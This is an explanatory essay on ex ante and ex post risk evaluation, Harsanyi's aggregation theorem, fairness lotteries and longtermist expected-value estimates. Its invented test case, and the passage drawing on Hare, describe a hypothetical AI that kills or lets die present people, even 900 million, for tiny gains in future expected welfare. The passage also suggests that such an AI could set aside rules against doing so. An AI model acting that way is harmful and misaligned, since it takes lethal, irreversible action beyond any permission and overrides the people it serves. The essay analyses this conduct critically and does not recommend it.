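# Ex ante and ex post evaluation of risk, and whether either protects present people from being sacrificed for expected future gains

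## What is the difference between judging people's prospects and judging outcomes?

Ex ante and ex post evaluation are two methods, used in welfare economics and the ethics of risk, for judging an act whose consequences are uncertain and affect more than one person. Someone evaluating ex ante first works out each person's prospects, meaning what the act might bring them and how likely each result is, and then combines these prospects into one judgement. Someone evaluating ex post first judges how good each possible outcome would be, taking everyone into account, and then weights these judgements by how likely each outcome is.

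*Inequality and Uncertainty* (Adler and Sanchirico 2006) introduces the difference with a new vaccine that would make most people better off but kill the few who react badly to it. The official who must approve it dislikes inequality, and the question is whether she should be reassured that everyone is equally likely to be one of the few. The vaccine treats people equally when judged ex ante, because they all face the same chances, but not when judged ex post, because in every possible outcome a few people die while the rest benefit.

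### Prospects, outcomes and the order of the steps

An *outcome* is one complete way things may turn out, with a definite level of well-being for every person. "Mount Vesuvius erupts this century" is not an outcome in this sense because, as Adler and Sanchirico point out, it leaves uncertain when the eruption comes and how much lava flows.

A person's *prospect* under an act is the set of well-being levels the act might give her, each with its probability. Her *expected well-being* is the average of those levels, weighted by probability, so an even chance of 80 or 20 has an expected well-being of 50. These numbers measure well-being, not money. A cautious person may prefer a sure $450 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, often because the second $500 would benefit her less than the first. A scale of well-being already reflects that difference.

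A table can represent an act, with a row for each person and a column for each state of the world, meaning each way the uncertainty may resolve. Each row is then a person's prospect, and each column is an outcome for everyone. Ex ante evaluation assigns a value to each person's prospect, then combines these values across people. Ex post evaluation assigns a value to the whole distribution in each outcome, then averages these values, weighted by the probability of each state.

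The order can change the answer. Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* gives an example with two people and two equally likely states. The version below adds names and uses a coin toss to represent the two states.

| Act | Person | Heads | Tails | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | Ann | 9 | 81 | 45 |
| Wide gap | Ben | 81 | 9 | 45 |
| Narrow gap | Ann | 25 | 64 | 44.5 |
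| Narrow gap | Ben | 64 | 25 | 44.5 |

Suppose we combine people's well-being by adding the square roots of their individual levels. Square roots grow more slowly as well-being rises, so an extra unit counts for more when it goes to someone who has little.

- Ex ante, the wide gap scores √45 + √45, about 13.42, and the narrow gap √44.5 + √44.5, about 13.34. The wide gap is better.
- Ex post, the wide gap scores 3 + 9 = 12 whichever way the coin lands, and the narrow gap 5 + 8 = 13. The narrow gap is better.

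Both calculations use the same people, probabilities and square roots. They differ only in whether they average over states before or after taking the square roots. Averaging first replaces Ann's 9 with her average of 45, so the result does not reflect the fact that somebody will end up with 9.

Adler and Sanchirico stress that both methods apply at the moment of choice, when the decision-maker does not know what will happen. The usual names are slightly misleading because "ex post" suggests hindsight. Adler and Sanchirico suggest "expected individual well-being" as a better label for ex ante and "expected social welfare" for ex post, but they keep the usual terms because the literature uses them.

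### What if everyone has a better prospect?

In the example both Ann and Ben have a better prospect with the wide gap, 45 against 44.5. The ex post calculation nevertheless favours the narrow one. It therefore breaks a principle that many people find obvious, *ex ante Pareto*: an act is better if it gives everyone a better prospect. (The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto.)

This seems to count seriously against judging ex post, because it is unclear whom the narrow gap benefits if neither of the two people concerned would choose it. Adler and Sanchirico reply with another case. One policy raises either Janet's or John's well-being by 900, with an even chance of each, while another raises both by 400 for certain. Each has an expected gain of 450 from the gamble, so each has reason to want it. But no outcome of the gamble leaves both better off than the sure policy would, since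 one gains 900 instead of 400 and the other gains nothing instead of 400. The Pareto principle applied to outcomes, under which a result is better if it leaves someone better off and no one worse off, therefore does not rule out the sure policy. On Adler and Sanchirico's view, Janet and John agree only about their prospects, and someone who cares how people actually end up may set that agreement aside.

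Adler and Sanchirico favour ex post evaluation, at least for anyone who thinks that policies should be judged by well-being alone. Mongin and Pivato find the wider debate inconclusive. They also warn that agreement can be spurious when people hold different beliefs. For example, two people may both favour a gamble because each wrongly expects to win. To avoid this complication, everything below assumes that everyone shares the same probabilities.

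The methods can also disagree when people's interests conflict. In another of Adler and Sanchirico's examples, Jim and June each have a well-being of 3.7 for certain under the status quo. A new policy would lead to one of two equally likely states. In the first, Jim has 4 and June has 0, and in the second, Jim has 9 and June has 4. Jim's expected well-being rises to 6.5 and June's falls to 2, so ex ante Pareto does not apply. With the square-root rule, the status quo scores 3.85, while the policy scores 3.96 ex ante and 3.5 ex post, so the policy is again better than the status quo by one method and worse by the other.

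The conflict disappears if the rule simply adds up well-being, without square roots. Ann and Ben's wide gap then comes to 90 and their narrow gap to 89, in whichever order one does the sums. Adler and Sanchirico show that if everyone counts alike and more well-being for someone is always an improvement, the two methods are guaranteed to agree only when the rule is a utilitarian sum. This also follows from a stronger theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

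*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) draws the distinction another way, by how one picks out the people whose claims one considers. This is useful for asking who could object to an act. Ex ante evaluation picks people out by a description that fits the same person whatever happens, such as a legal name, so Ann can object to her own prospect. Ex post evaluation uses a description that depends on the result, such as "the person who would die if not treated". This allows "whoever ends up with 9" to object to an outcome, although nobody yet knows who that is.

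### Expected welfare and the size of the future

An AI built to choose whichever act has the highest expected total welfare would make the same choices whether it judged ex ante or ex post, because it only adds welfare up. Most of the welfare it adds up lies in the future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10^24. They also test their argument on a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted one of 10^14. Reducing the near-term risk of human extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth as much as saving a million lives on the restricted estimate, and ten quadrillion (10^16) on the main one. Greaves and MacAskill are mainly concerned with how a society should spend its money, and their claim about the available benefits covers only those attainable "without net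 near-future harm". A bare instruction to maximise the total has no such limit. If the only way to obtain that reduction were to let 900,000 people die, an AI following the instruction would let them die, even on the restricted estimate. Would a different rule, applied ex ante or ex post, prevent this?

Some of the estimates require much stronger assumptions than others. The restricted figure of 100 trillion lives follows if humanity stays on Earth for about as long as a typical mammal species, 10,000 centuries, with 10 billion lives in each. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper reaches the same figure from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years at that rate. For comparison, *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) cites an estimate that around 100 billion people have lived so far.

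Greaves and MacAskill take six scenarios from Newberry's work, ranging from 10^14 future lives to 10^45 for a Milky Way full of digital life. The larger figures depend on settling space or on conscious digital minds. The largest figure dominates an average over numbers this far apart, even if it is very improbable. A 0.01% credence that biological humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives by itself. Greaves and MacAskill understand why someone might distrust an argument driven by tiny credences in speculative scenarios, so they include the two lower estimates. People also disagree about how much anyone can do for these future people. Curran is convinced by David Thorstad's argument that reducing existential risk has a far lower expected value than longtermists might claim.

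### The test case

Curran describes a choice with a similar structure. A philanthropist can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die or fund research on AI security. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of death in an AI catastrophe for each of 100 million people, which saves 50 lives in expectation. Curran asks whom to help, whereas the case below concerns an act that causes present people to die.

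This example is invented, uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and is not a forecast of what any real system will face.

A good life has a well-being of 60, and a neutral life, which is neither good nor bad for the person living it, has 0. Death now also has 0, which is a simplification because it ignores whatever the victim has already enjoyed. If the AI does nothing, all 8 billion present people will have good lives. There will also be 10^15 future people, ten times the restricted estimate. Either they will all have good lives or they will all have neutral ones, with equal probability.

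The AI can perform an act that raises this chance by one in a million. The same future people exist either way, and no present person gains anything. The act comes in three versions, each with 1,000 expected deaths.

| Version | Who is at risk | Number of deaths | Expected well-being of a present person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-victims | 1,000 named people, who die for certain | exactly 1,000 | 0 for the named, 60 for everyone else |
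| Independent-risk | everyone separately, at 1 in 8 million | almost certainly between 900 and 1,100 | 59.9999925 |
| Shared-risk | everyone together, at 1 in 8 million | almost certainly none, otherwise all 8 billion | 59.9999925 |

The act raises each future person's expected well-being from 30 to 30.00006. Because 10^15 people receive this tiny improvement, their total expected gain is 60 billion units, as much as a billion good lives. The expected loss to present people is 1,000 × 60 = 60,000 units in every version, so the expected gain is a million times the loss. In the known-victims version, however, the thousand deaths are certain and have only a one-in-a-million chance of benefiting anyone.

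The future gain is net of these costs, so the one-in-a-million figure already accounts for any damage the present deaths would do to the future. This matters most in the shared-risk version, because the death of everyone now alive would ordinarily mean that nobody comes after them. Here we assume that the future people would still exist. This assumption is artificial, but it lets us consider the loss of present lives separately from the loss of the future.

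In the table, the independent-risk and shared-risk versions have identical rows, because each present person has the same prospect in both. Their columns are very different, since about a thousand people die in the independent-risk version and either none or 8 billion die in the shared-risk version. The known-victims and independent-risk versions have similar columns, ignoring names and small variations in the number of deaths, because about a thousand people die in nearly every outcome of both. But their rows differ, since a thousand people are certain to die in the known-victims version and nobody is in the independent-risk version. A view that distinguishes the independent-risk version from the shared-risk one must therefore depend on something other than each person's prospect. To distinguish the known-victims version from the independent-risk one, a view must depend on more than how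 many people die. Ex ante Pareto alone cannot settle any of the three, because each worsens some present people's prospects while improving those of future people.

In another variant, the 10^15 future people exist only if the act succeeds, so the even chance no longer applies. The act has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing them all into existence with good lives. The losses to present people come in the same three versions. Greaves and MacAskill discuss real examples of both set-ups. Preventing extinction affects whether future people exist, while shaping the development of advanced AI may affect how well a large future population lives.

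The variant makes no difference to an AI that maximises the expected total, because a person who never exists adds nothing to the sum and the expected gain is still 60 billion units. It does raise a difficulty for anyone who starts from individuals. A prospect lists the levels of well-being that an act might give someone, but a person who never exists has no level of well-being, not even zero, so if the AI holds back, that is worse for nobody.

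## Why did Harsanyi think the two approaches must agree?

By the early 1950s economists had largely stopped assuming that social welfare is a sum. They agreed that a measure of it should rise when one person becomes better off and nobody else becomes worse off, and they left the rest of the formula to each person's values. Both the square-root rule and a plain sum meet that condition. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) argued that we have much less choice under risk. If we evaluate risky acts consistently and accept whatever everyone agrees on, we have to add people's utilities. The sum is the same whether we start with people's prospects or with outcomes.

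### The theorem

A *lottery*, in this literature, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, so the acts in the tables above are lotteries. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three premises about how to rank them:

- **Expected utility for individuals.** Each person's ranking of lotteries, from better to worse for that person, obeys expected utility theory.
- **Expected utility for society.** The overall ranking obeys it too.
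- **Ex ante Pareto.** If two lotteries are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall.

This version of ex ante Pareto is fuller than the one above because it covers ties as well as improvements. The proof relies mostly on the part about ties.

Someone's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory if we can give every outcome a number, its *utility*, so that one lottery ranks above another exactly when its probability-weighted average utility is higher. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) uses fruit to show how these numbers can be assigned. Suppose you like bananas most and coconuts least. If a strawberry is exactly as good for you as a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, its utility is 0.7 on a scale from coconut (0)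 to banana (1). The theory rests on four axioms. Critics mostly attack independence, the axiom that if one lottery is better than another, mixing each with the same chance of some third lottery does not change which is better.

From these premises Harsanyi derived the formula

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

where W(p) is the overall value of lottery p, Uᵢ(p) is its expected utility for person i, each a is a positive weight, and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. Harsanyi later described the philosophical assumptions behind it as "almost trivial".

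Harsanyi's conditions exclude many rules, including the square-root rule. Ann and Ben's case showed that applying this rule ex post breaks ex ante Pareto. Applying it ex ante instead breaks expected utility for society. The outcome with Ann at 9 and Ben at 81 scores 12, and so does the reverse, yet a coin toss between them scores 13.42. Under expected utility theory, the toss must also score 12. Anyone who wants to avoid Harsanyi's conclusion therefore has to give up at least one of those conditions. The economist Peter Diamond gave up expected utility for society, while Adler and Sanchirico give up ex ante Pareto.

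### Why only a weighted sum fits

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the central step of the proof with another fruit example. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and a coconut is the worst thing either can get. They compare two coin tosses.

| Toss | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | both get coconuts |
| Apart | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

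In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall. By expected utility for society, the value of each toss is the average of the values of its two results. If "both get coconuts" has value 0, then half the value of apple-and-strawberry equals half the value of the apple alone plus half the value of the strawberry alone. Doubling both sides shows that the value of the two good things together is the sum of their separate values. The overall value therefore includes no bonus when people do well together and no penalty when one does well and the other badly.

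The general argument does the same for any number of people and any utilities.

1. List every person's expected utility under a lottery. By ex ante Pareto, two lotteries with the same list are equally good, so overall value depends only on the list. Call this dependence F.
2. Mix two lotteries, with a chance *t* of the first and 1 − *t* of the second. Each person's expected utility mixes in the same proportions, so a mixture of lists *u* and *v* gives the list *tu* + (1 − *t*)*v*.
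3. Overall value must mix in the same proportions too, by expected utility for society. So F(*tu* + (1 − *t*)*v*) = *t*F(*u*) + (1 − *t*)F(*v*).
4. This equation rules out any curve in F, including the curve of a square root. F has to be a weighted sum of the utilities plus a constant.

The part of ex ante Pareto about ties is enough for this result, but it allows some weights to be negative, in which case one person's gain would make things worse overall. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (Hosoya, 2023) gives a modern proof that the weights can all be chosen to be positive if we add the requirement about improvements.

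Once we have a sum, the order of the steps stops mattering. If pₛ is the probability of state s and uᵢ(s) is what person i gets in it, then

Σᵢ aᵢ Σₛ pₛuᵢ(s) = Σₛ pₛ Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ(s).

The left side sums the products row by row, and the right side sums the same products column by column. With Jim and June weighted equally, the new policy's expected values of 6.5 for Jim and 2 for June add up to 8.5. By column, the totals in the two states are 4 and 13, which also average 8.5. The status quo comes to 7.4 either way.

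The test case has the same structure as the two coin tosses. Each person's prospect is the same whether the risks are independent or shared, so Harsanyi's premises imply that the two versions are equally good. On those premises, it doesn't matter whether about a thousand people will almost certainly die or there is a one in 8 million chance that all 8 billion will. Many people would care which it is, and for them it is not trivial that ex ante Pareto ranks two options as equally good whenever everyone's prospects are the same.

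Later work has relaxed some of the premises and still derived a weighted sum. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, allow each person to have several utility functions and to withhold judgement where these conflict. For such cases, they add the principle that society should not consider one lottery at least as good as another if nobody does. It follows that, for every way of picking one utility function per person, some social utility function is a weighted sum of those picked.

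### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had another argument for adding utilities, which he first sketched in 1953. Imagine an observer who must choose between societies without knowing who in them she will be. She has an equal chance of taking anyone's place, and she would take on that person's tastes along with their circumstances. If she chooses by expected utility, she values each society at the average of its members' utilities:

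W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n.

Harsanyi's observer argument gives everyone equal weight because the observer imagines having an equal chance of being each person. His aggregation theorem involves no such imagining and allows the weights to differ. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, a forum post, notes that one could add an assumption of equality to the theorem, but that Harsanyi thought this unnecessary because a rational person with impersonal preferences would already use average utility.

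The observer, though, has to imagine having other people's preferences, which is much stranger than accepting a unanimous verdict. As Mongin and Pivato put the worry, Alice can imagine having some of Cleopatra's preferences but presumably not all of them, and if she gives up all of her own, it is unclear who is judging. John Rawls also used a choice made in ignorance to find principles of justice, but he rejected the equal probabilities. On his *maximin* principle, one arrangement is better than another if the worst-off do better under it. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, describe Harsanyi's later complaint that absolute priority for the worst-off could have extreme results, possibly even civil war. They doubt that the results must be so extreme, because in work on taxation the need to preserve incentives moderates maximin policies.

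In the known-victims version of the test case, the observer has an equal chance of being any present or future person, so her chance of being one of the thousand is about one in a trillion. She will almost certainly be a future person, whose prospect the act improves by 0.00006 units. Her expected loss is about 0.00000000006 units, a millionth of her expected gain, so she would tell the AI to go ahead. A present person who already knows that she is one of the thousand might reasonably ask why she should be bound by a choice the observer made without knowing who she would be.

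### What the theorem leaves open

The weights are positive, but as Harsanyi saw in 1955, nothing in the premises makes them equal. We can always make them equal by rescaling the utilities, but this achieves very little, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. If we double all of Ann's numbers and halve her weight, the formula ranks everything as before. To say that Ann and Ben count equally, we first need a scale on which their gains are comparable.

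The economist Amartya Sen objected to Harsanyi's result partly for this reason. Mongin (1994) reports that Sen wanted utilities that we can formulate independently and weights that stay the same when the utilities change. Mongin answered part of this objection with a version of the theorem that considers many possible sets of utilities at once and keeps the weights fixed across them.

Unequal weights could protect present people. The expected gain in the test case is a million times the expected loss, so the act would lower the weighted sum if each present person's weight were more than a million times each future person's. Harsanyi's premises allow such weights but give no reason to adopt them. Some economists read the individuals in the formula as successive generations and the weights as discount factors, so that later generations count for less.

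Sen and the economist John Weymark raised the deeper objection that Harsanyi's utilities may not measure well-being. The utilities represent how good lotteries are for a person, which may differ from how well her life goes in each outcome. Suppose it is best for Ann and Ben each to be cautious even about well-being itself, so that each one's prospects should be ranked by the average square root of well-being. The wide gap then gives each of them an average of 6 and the narrow gap 6.5, so the narrow gap is now better for both. Harsanyi's sum also favours it, whether we start with rows or columns. The two methods still agree, but on a sum of square roots rather than the utilitarian's total of well-being.

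In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves replies that the objection assumes well-being was already a precise quantity before anyone chose a way to measure it. On her account, early utilitarians could say which of two lives went better, but they had not specified what it meant for one to be better by a given amount. Harsanyi offered one way to specify this and then asked whether the resulting version of utilitarianism was true. She concludes that the dispute is largely about what "well-being" means.

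Mongin and Pivato are less sure. They accept that the premises alone do not make utility a measure of well-being, but they note that further axioms can, and that the critics often go from saying it might not be one to saying it is not. A separate theorem by Harvey yields a weighted sum of numbers that measure how strongly people's situations improve. Hosoya proved that, under fairly general conditions, these numbers must coincide with the ones from lotteries if both Harvey's theorem and Harsanyi's hold. This should worry both sides. Hosoya takes it as a sign that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks, since nothing in either theorem appears to link the two kinds of number.

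None of this changes the verdict on the test case, where everyone ends up at either 60 or 0. If we use the same increasing function of well-being for everybody, whichever function it is, each victim loses as much as each future person stands to gain, so the expected gain is still a million times the loss.

The theorem also assumes a fixed population. Greaves states it for a finite set of people who exist whichever act is chosen, so it gives no ranking when an act affects who will live. For a fixed population, Harsanyi could treat the sum and the average as equivalent, since they differ only by a constant factor. His premises do not determine which to use when the population varies, and the two rank the acts differently in the variant where the 10^15 future people exist only if the act succeeds. If the AI does nothing, the average is 60. If it acts and succeeds, the average is slightly below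 60, because the newcomers have the same good lives as everyone else and a thousand people have died. If it acts and fails, the average is 59.9999925 in the known-victims version. An AI that maximises the average would therefore do nothing, while one that maximises the total would act.

Getting from the theorem to total utilitarianism requires treating utility as well-being on a common scale and giving everyone equal weight. If the number of people can vary, one must also include every life that is ever lived and count a life that never happens as adding nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention a further argument of Harsanyi's, the *separability theorem*, which aims to justify the summing without appealing to probability, but it too concerns how to combine people's utilities.

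### When people disagree about the probabilities

So far everyone has used the same probabilities. Economists usually follow Leonard Savage in allowing each person to have their own, and Mongin and Pivato show that ex ante and ex post evaluation then no longer agree. Suppose two people have different utility functions but rank at least one pair of acts the same way. If they and society all obey Savage's version of expected utility theory, and society also respects ex ante Pareto, the two people must have identical probabilities. People differ in both what they want and what they believe, so one of these premises must be given up.

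If A and B share the same probabilities, the terms for state 1 are p₁u_A + p₁u_B, so we can take out p₁ and add the utilities first. If they have different probabilities, the terms are p_A u_A + p_B u_B, which have no common probability to take out. Society then has no single probability for state 1 that would reproduce both people's calculations.

Mongin and Pivato give a numerical example of the spurious agreement mentioned earlier. The version here has larger possible losses, so that the totals also conflict.

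| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected by that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| B's probability | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| A's utility from the gamble | 20 | −25 | 2 |
| B's utility from the gamble | −25 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | −5 | −5 | |

Each expects to gain 2 from the gamble and would have 0 without it, so ex ante it looks better for everyone. But their combined loss is 5 whichever state occurs, so someone who adds up utilities ex post will refuse the gamble, whatever probabilities she uses. Mongin calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. A and B both approve of the gamble only because their opposite beliefs happen to offset their opposite interests.

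One repair is to respect unanimity only when people also agree about the relevant probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed this in 2004, and showed that society's utilities are then a weighted sum of people's utilities, and its probabilities a weighted average of theirs. Mongin and Pivato reply with a case about private information. Three states have probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. A learns that the third state is false, and B learns that the first is. Each now gives the middle state a probability of about 4%, and so does their average, although anyone who knew what both had learned would know that the middle state is true. If a bet pays both of them in every state except the middle one, they agree on its odds and both want it, so under the repaired principle society should take it, even though it is certain to lose.

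Relaxing expected utility theory does not restore agreement between the two approaches, so long as society still prefers an act whose results are better in every state. Judging only ex post does not fully avoid the problem either. Mongin and Pivato cite an argument by Hild, Jeffrey and Risse that a final outcome under one description is still a gamble under a more detailed one, so an ex post evaluator who keeps adding detail may keep reversing her preference.

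The test case avoids this difficulty only by stipulation. A real AI might put the chance of improvement at one in a million while the people whose lives it would take put it at zero. By their estimate, the act would cause a loss and benefit no one. Future people have no beliefs about the act yet, so somebody else would have to choose the probabilities used to evaluate their prospects.

### The utilitarian verdict on the test case

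With shared probabilities and equal weights, the expected gain of 6 × 10^10 units far exceeds the expected loss of 60,000, so a total utilitarian performs the act in all three versions. We can use the shared-risk version to check Harsanyi's claim that the order of adding doesn't matter. If we add by rows, 8 billion people each lose 0.0000075 units in expectation, for a total of 60,000. Adding by columns gives the same total, because the disaster causes a loss of 480 billion units and has a probability of one in 8 million.

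The expected gain equals a billion good lives, so a total utilitarian would act even if the AI had to kill 900 million named people. With a thousand victims, any improvement in the future people's chance greater than one in a trillion would be enough.

Ex ante Pareto applies only to lotteries on which everyone agrees, so it cannot by itself settle a case where some people lose and others gain. Harsanyi's theorem reaches such cases by also assuming expected utility for society, which requires the rest of the ranking to be consistent with the lotteries on which everyone agrees. Together, these premises establish only that the social ranking follows a weighted sum of individual utilities. The verdict in a particular case also depends on the weights and on which people are included in the sum.

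If only present people count, the same sum rules out the act in every version, because it contains a loss of 60,000 units and no gain. Ex ante Pareto, restricted to present people, favours doing nothing even without the sum, since the act makes some of their prospects worse and none better. If only future people count, ex ante Pareto favours acting. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post that applies the theorem to an AI meant to act on people's behalf, begins by numbering the people and concludes that the AI must maximise the expected value of some weighted sum of their utilities. What such an AI would do in the test case therefore depends largely on who is included in that numbered list.

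Harsanyi might not have endorsed the sacrifice. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977) he defended *rule utilitarianism*, which judges general rules by their effects on total or average utility and requires acts to follow the best ones. He thought these rules would include individual rights that nobody may override for social benefit, except in extreme emergencies. These rights could protect the thousand named people, unless a one-in-a-million chance for 10^15 others counts as an extreme emergency.

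The philosopher R. M. Hare gives a reason to doubt that the protection would extend to a very capable AI. He thinks ordinary people should stick to good general principles because they lack information and reason badly under pressure. The closer someone comes to perfect information and judgement, the more freely she can depart from those principles in unusual cases. On Hare's account, an AI that really knew the probabilities in the test case would have little reason to stick to a rule against the act.

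## Does fairness in people's chances protect anyone?

In a 1967 comment, Peter Diamond accepted Harsanyi's requirement of expected utility for individuals but rejected it for society. He argued that applying it to society conflicts with the ordinary idea that if two people have an equal claim to something only one can have, it is better to toss a coin than to pick one of them. If he is right, a sum of well-being leaves out something we owe people, and we might owe it to the present people in the test case too.

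### Diamond's coin toss

Suppose Ann and Ben both need a medicine, but there is only one dose, and neither has a better claim to it. Whoever gets the dose has a well-being of 1, and the other has 0.

| Policy | Person | Heads | Tails | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give it to Ann | Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | Ann | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin | Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

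Diamond preferred the toss because it gives Ben "a fair shake". Harsanyi's sum with equal weights ranks the toss and giving the dose outright equally, since the total is 1 whoever gets it. Unequal weights don't justify the toss either, because the sum is then highest when the dose goes outright to whoever has the larger weight.

The preference for the toss violates the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if two results are equally good, mixing each with the same chance of a third produces two equally good mixtures. "Ann gets the dose" and "Ben gets the dose" are equally good. If each is mixed with an even chance of "Ann gets the dose", the first mixture gives Ann the dose for certain and the second is the coin toss, so by the axiom the two policies should be equally good. Diamond replied that an individual can reasonably care only about how things end up, while society also has an interest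 in how it chooses.

The conflict also arises in less symmetrical examples. Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, consider someone dividing money between herself and another person. She would rather take 8 and leave the other 5 than have 7 each. Now suppose a coin will be tossed. If it lands heads, she gets 1,000 and the other person gets nothing. She chooses in advance between the same two divisions for tails. She may now prefer 7 each, to make up for the other person's bad luck on heads. Independence forbids this change, because the result on heads is the same whichever she chooses.

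### Can Harsanyi's sum accommodate the toss?

According to Epstein and Segal's *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992), Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975 by denying that lotteries make an allocation fairer. Even if they did, he argued, officials would not need to hold them, because "the great biological lottery produced by nature" has already distributed advantages at random. He suggested that if randomness were so valuable, we should want to use genetic engineering to reshuffle everyone's genes.

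Epstein and Segal agree that we shouldn't reshuffle them, but for a different reason. Viewed from before birth, the outcome was already decided by chance, and a second random draw adds nothing. They also note Amartya Sen's reply that a utilitarian would be indifferent to the reshuffling, so the example gives utilitarianism little support.

In any case, Harsanyi's appeal to nature would make any selection of victims count as a fair lottery when viewed from early enough, however prejudiced the person choosing. In the known-victims version of the test case, for example, one could say that nature had already drawn lots when it determined who would be among the thousand.

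The philosopher John Broome suggested keeping expected utility theory and counting the unfairness as part of the outcome. Suppose being passed over without a chance is worse for Ben by 0.2 units. Giving Ann the dose outright then totals 0.8, while the toss still totals 1. Independence still holds because "Ann gets it after a fair toss" and "Ann gets it as the favourite" now count as different outcomes.

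This is a natural way to describe what is wrong with favouritism, but it creates a problem for Harsanyi's proof, which allows us to combine any outcome with any probability. One of the lotteries to be ranked would therefore make it certain that Ann gets the dose after a fair toss, but a toss with a certain result isn't fair. The 0.2 must also come from a separate theory of fairness, since equal chances don't guarantee fair treatment. Adler and Sanchirico adapt an example of Broome's in which an official can give a good to the shorter of two people, or research their family trees and give it to whoever has less Jewish ancestry. The second option gives both people an equal chance, since nobody yet knows what the research will find, but that doesn't make it any fairer.

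Broome's proposal would also barely protect the thousand named victims. To outweigh the expected gain of 60 billion units, the unfairness would have to harm each of them by about 60 million units, the value of a million good lives. The AI could also remove that harm by drawing lots.

### A welfare function that prefers the toss

Epstein and Segal instead follow Diamond in giving up independence for society. They keep expected utility for individuals, ex ante Pareto and a technical continuity condition, and replace independence with two other axioms:

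- **Mixture symmetry.** If two options are equally good, a one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second is as good as the reverse. The same holds for any other pair of probabilities. Independence implies this axiom but is stronger.
- **Randomization preference.** If two options are equally good overall, but one person does better under the first and another under the second, an even chance of each is better than either. This contradicts independence, under which the even chance would be only as good as either option.

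They prove that social welfare must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, meaning that it contains their squares and the products of pairs. For two people whom it treats alike, one such function is

W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are their expected utilities and λ is at least 0 and less than 1. With λ at 0.5, giving Ann the dose scores 0.5. A lottery that gives her a two-thirds chance scores about 0.72, as does one that gives her a one-third chance. The even toss scores 0.75, the highest of all. If λ were 1, the function would be the square of the total and would rank everything as Harsanyi's sum does.

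For larger populations, the same function amounts to the square of people's average expected utility minus a penalty for how widely their expected utilities vary. It is therefore an ex ante function that penalises unequal prospects rather than unequal results. Another of Fudenberg and Levine's results shows the drawback most clearly. Many people might prefer a toss in which two people win or lose together to one in which only one of them can win. No function of expected utilities alone can reflect that preference, because everyone's prospect is the same in both, as in Ann and Bob's two tosses for fruit.

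### What is a chance worth to the person who has it?

So far we have assumed that a half chance of the medicine is worth half as much as the medicine. If that is wrong, a planner who only adds up the value of people's prospects might prefer the toss without caring about equality. Suppose the medicine is worth 1 and a half chance of it is worth 0.6 each to Ann and Ben. The toss then gives them a total of 1.2, while handing the dose to Ann gives only 1.

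However, theories of risk often imply that the toss is worse than giving the medicine to one person outright. A common alternative to expected utility theory represents caution by giving a chance less weight than its probability, for example by squaring the probability. A half chance of the medicine is then worth a quarter as much as the medicine itself, so the toss totals 0.5 across the two people, compared with 1 for giving it outright. A planner who wants the largest total will therefore avoid the toss. She could still prefer it if she disliked inequality enough. In general, if she respects ex ante Pareto, her aversion to inequality has to exceed people's own aversion to risk, and there is no obvious reason why it always should.

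A more promising idea is to treat chances as goods with diminishing marginal value, like money or food. Going from no chance to a half chance would then be worth more than going from a half chance to certainty, so sharing chances would increase total value, as sharing food often does. This also fits the well-documented preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. But people might not value chances this way, or might do so to different degrees. If Ann's first half chance is worth more to her than Ben's is to him, a biased lottery may produce the most total value, whereas Diamond was defending a fair one.

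### Machina's mother

A preference for tossing coins seems to have no natural stopping point. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina illustrated this with a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Benjamin gets her to confirm this, and then loses the toss. He argues that she should toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. If she accepts this argument once, she'll have to accept it after every toss, and neither child will ever get the treat.

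The standard answer, which Machina's mother gives, is that Benjamin has had his chance. Epstein and Segal make this precise by evaluating her choice, even after the toss, as part of the whole plan, including the outcome that didn't happen. Before the first toss, each child had a half chance. If the plan had been to toss again whenever Abigail won, Benjamin would have had a three-quarters chance and Abigail a quarter. With λ at 0.5, that plan scores about 0.69 and the single toss scores 0.75, so the mother should keep to the result.

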